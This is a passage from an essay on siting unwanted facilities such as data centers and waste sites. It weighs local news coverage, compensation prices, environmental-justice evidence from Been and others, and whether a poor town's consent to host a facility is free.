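Residents are more likely to hear about a project early if their county has several local news outlets. By the month a project first appeared in Miklian's records, journalists had covered it in 60% of counties with at least three outlets and 40% of counties with fewer. Counties with more outlets probably differ in other ways too, such as having more people.

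Early coverage seems to help residents take part more than it helps them get restrictions adopted. Records of citizen action already existed in 22 of 95 counties with coverage and in nine of 96 without it. But over the next five months, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted restrictions, as did 10 of 82 without it. These figures don't confirm Miklian's suggestion that residents of places with little local news are less able to resist. In the 15 counties where reporters gave the date of an upcoming meeting or vote, the median notice was 12 days, which leaves very little time to find an engineer and check a noise study.

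### Do poorer places end up as hosts?

Even when residents know the facts and have time to think, a developer that builds wherever people ask for the least money will tend to build in poorer places, because people with higher incomes ask for more.

Choosing the site with the lowest price can also disturb more people. Imagine that 1,000 households live near a site in a poor town and would accept $10,000 each, while 400 households live near a site in a rich town and want $50,000 each. The noise is equally bad at both. The developer would have to pay $10 million in the poor town and $20 million in the rich one, so it builds in the poor town and disturbs 1,000 households instead of 400. The prices reflect how badly people need money as well as how much they dislike noise.

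One small study, Nannini's *Feasibility of Negotiated Compensation as an Economic Solution to Environmental Injustice* (2003), found no such pattern. Nannini asked 140 adults whether they would accept a cement plant, a recycling center or a plant nursery nearby in return for benefits such as parks or better security. Forty-one percent would accept at least one benefit for the cement plant, and willingness was unrelated to socioeconomic status. But Nannini offered fixed benefits and didn't ask people to name a price, so richer people could still want much more. Respondents of all kinds preferred benefits for the whole neighborhood to benefits for their own household.

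Companies and officials may also pick poor places without paying anyone. In *What's Fairness Got to Do with It?* (1993), the law professor Vicki Been argued that officials often choose the neighborhoods least able to protest effectively. She quoted a 1984 report in which a consultant advised a California waste agency to keep incinerators at least five miles from middle-class and richer neighborhoods, because people there had better resources to fight them. Residents who sued over discriminatory siting generally lost, since American courts required proof that officials had intended to discriminate.

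Been then asked what a fair distribution would look like and found that lawmakers had several incompatible ideas. New York City adopted "fair share" criteria in 1990 so that each borough and each community within it would take its share of unwanted facilities. One bill in Congress would have halted new toxic chemical facilities in the 100 most contaminated areas if research showed serious harm to health. Another would have blocked new waste facilities in disadvantaged communities that already had one. Been concluded that every leading theory of fair siting faces serious philosophical and practical objections.

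Even measuring a fair share is difficult. In *Locally Undesirable Land Uses in Minority Neighborhoods* (1994), Been compares a community of 5,000 people, 12% of them people of color, with one of 1,000 people, 20% of them people of color. If people of color make up 12% of the national population, a facility in the smaller community would count as unfair by the usual measure. Yet it would expose 200 people of color, compared with 600 if it were in the larger community.

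There is strong evidence that poor and minority households live closer to waste sites and other sources of pollution. *The Political Economy of Environmental Justice* (Banzhaf, 2011) describes the pattern as quite robust across kinds of pollution. By one count that Nannini cites, 82% of Houston's waste facilities were in Black communities, although Black residents were 28% of the population.

Most early studies looked only at who lived near the facilities at the time of the research, so they could not show whether the facilities went to poor neighborhoods or the neighborhoods became poor afterward. A landfill can lower house prices and prompt people who can afford it to leave. Poorer people then move in because the housing is cheap, and discrimination elsewhere in the housing market can limit where Black families live.

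To separate these explanations, Been revisited two well-known studies and checked who lived near the facilities when they were sited. In both, the host neighborhoods were already disproportionately poor or Black. In the larger study, the neighborhoods also became poorer and more heavily Black afterward, and property values fell, but the smaller study found no such change. Been warned that both samples were too small to settle the cause.

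A fair-share rule can correct biased siting, but if poorer people later move toward the facilities, lawmakers would also have to deal with the housing market, as Resources' *Unpopular Neighbors* points out.

Data centers may not follow the same pattern as waste sites. Loudoun County, Virginia, is one of the richest counties in the United States. House prices near data centers have also held up on average, so we have less reason to expect richer residents to leave, except perhaps on the nearest streets. The gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis, which are close to mostly Black neighborhoods, fit the waste-site pattern more closely. Data centers that generate their own power may therefore deserve closer scrutiny on this point than those that draw it from the grid.

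### When a poor town says yes

Some critics doubt that a poor town can freely agree to host an unwanted facility, even if its residents vote for it. If a town can't repair its school without the developer's money, it is giving up its quiet for something that richer towns get from ordinary taxes. The developer can also take advantage of the town's need. A town that would lose $5 million might settle for $6 million from a project with $70 million to share, because it would otherwise get nothing.

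Defenders of these bargains reply that the town was poor before the developer arrived. If the state turns down the offer on the town's behalf, the town stays poor, its school stays unrepaired, and it has one less way to change either. Jay and Umatilla both objected when a state's pause threatened a project or revenue they wanted. It would be odd to respect a rich suburb's refusal as self-government but dismiss a poor town's acceptance as desperation.

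Several safeguards could make a poor town's consent more trustworthy while leaving the decision to the town. A state could set limits on noise and pollution that no town may trade for money, as the siting credo recommends. It could also make the developer pay for a lawyer and an engineer chosen by the town, so that the town has some idea what its site is worth before naming a price. A town that knew about the $70 million would be much less likely to settle for $6 million.

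A fair-share rule could stop developers from returning to the same few places, but it might also stop a town like Umatilla from hosting another data center it wants. In both rich and poor towns, direct payments to the nearest households would protect the people a local majority can outvote.

Some evidence suggests that fairer procedures also make people more willing to host. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1996), in *Fair siting procedures*, used survey data to study why people oppose nuclear waste repositories near their hometowns. Their willingness to host one depended largely on the risks and economic effects they expected, but taking the siting rules into account improved the predictions. People were more willing to host when they found the rules acceptable, and the acceptable rules were essentially the fair ones. Part of this link could run the other way, since people who already favor a facility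 may be more likely to approve of the process behind it.
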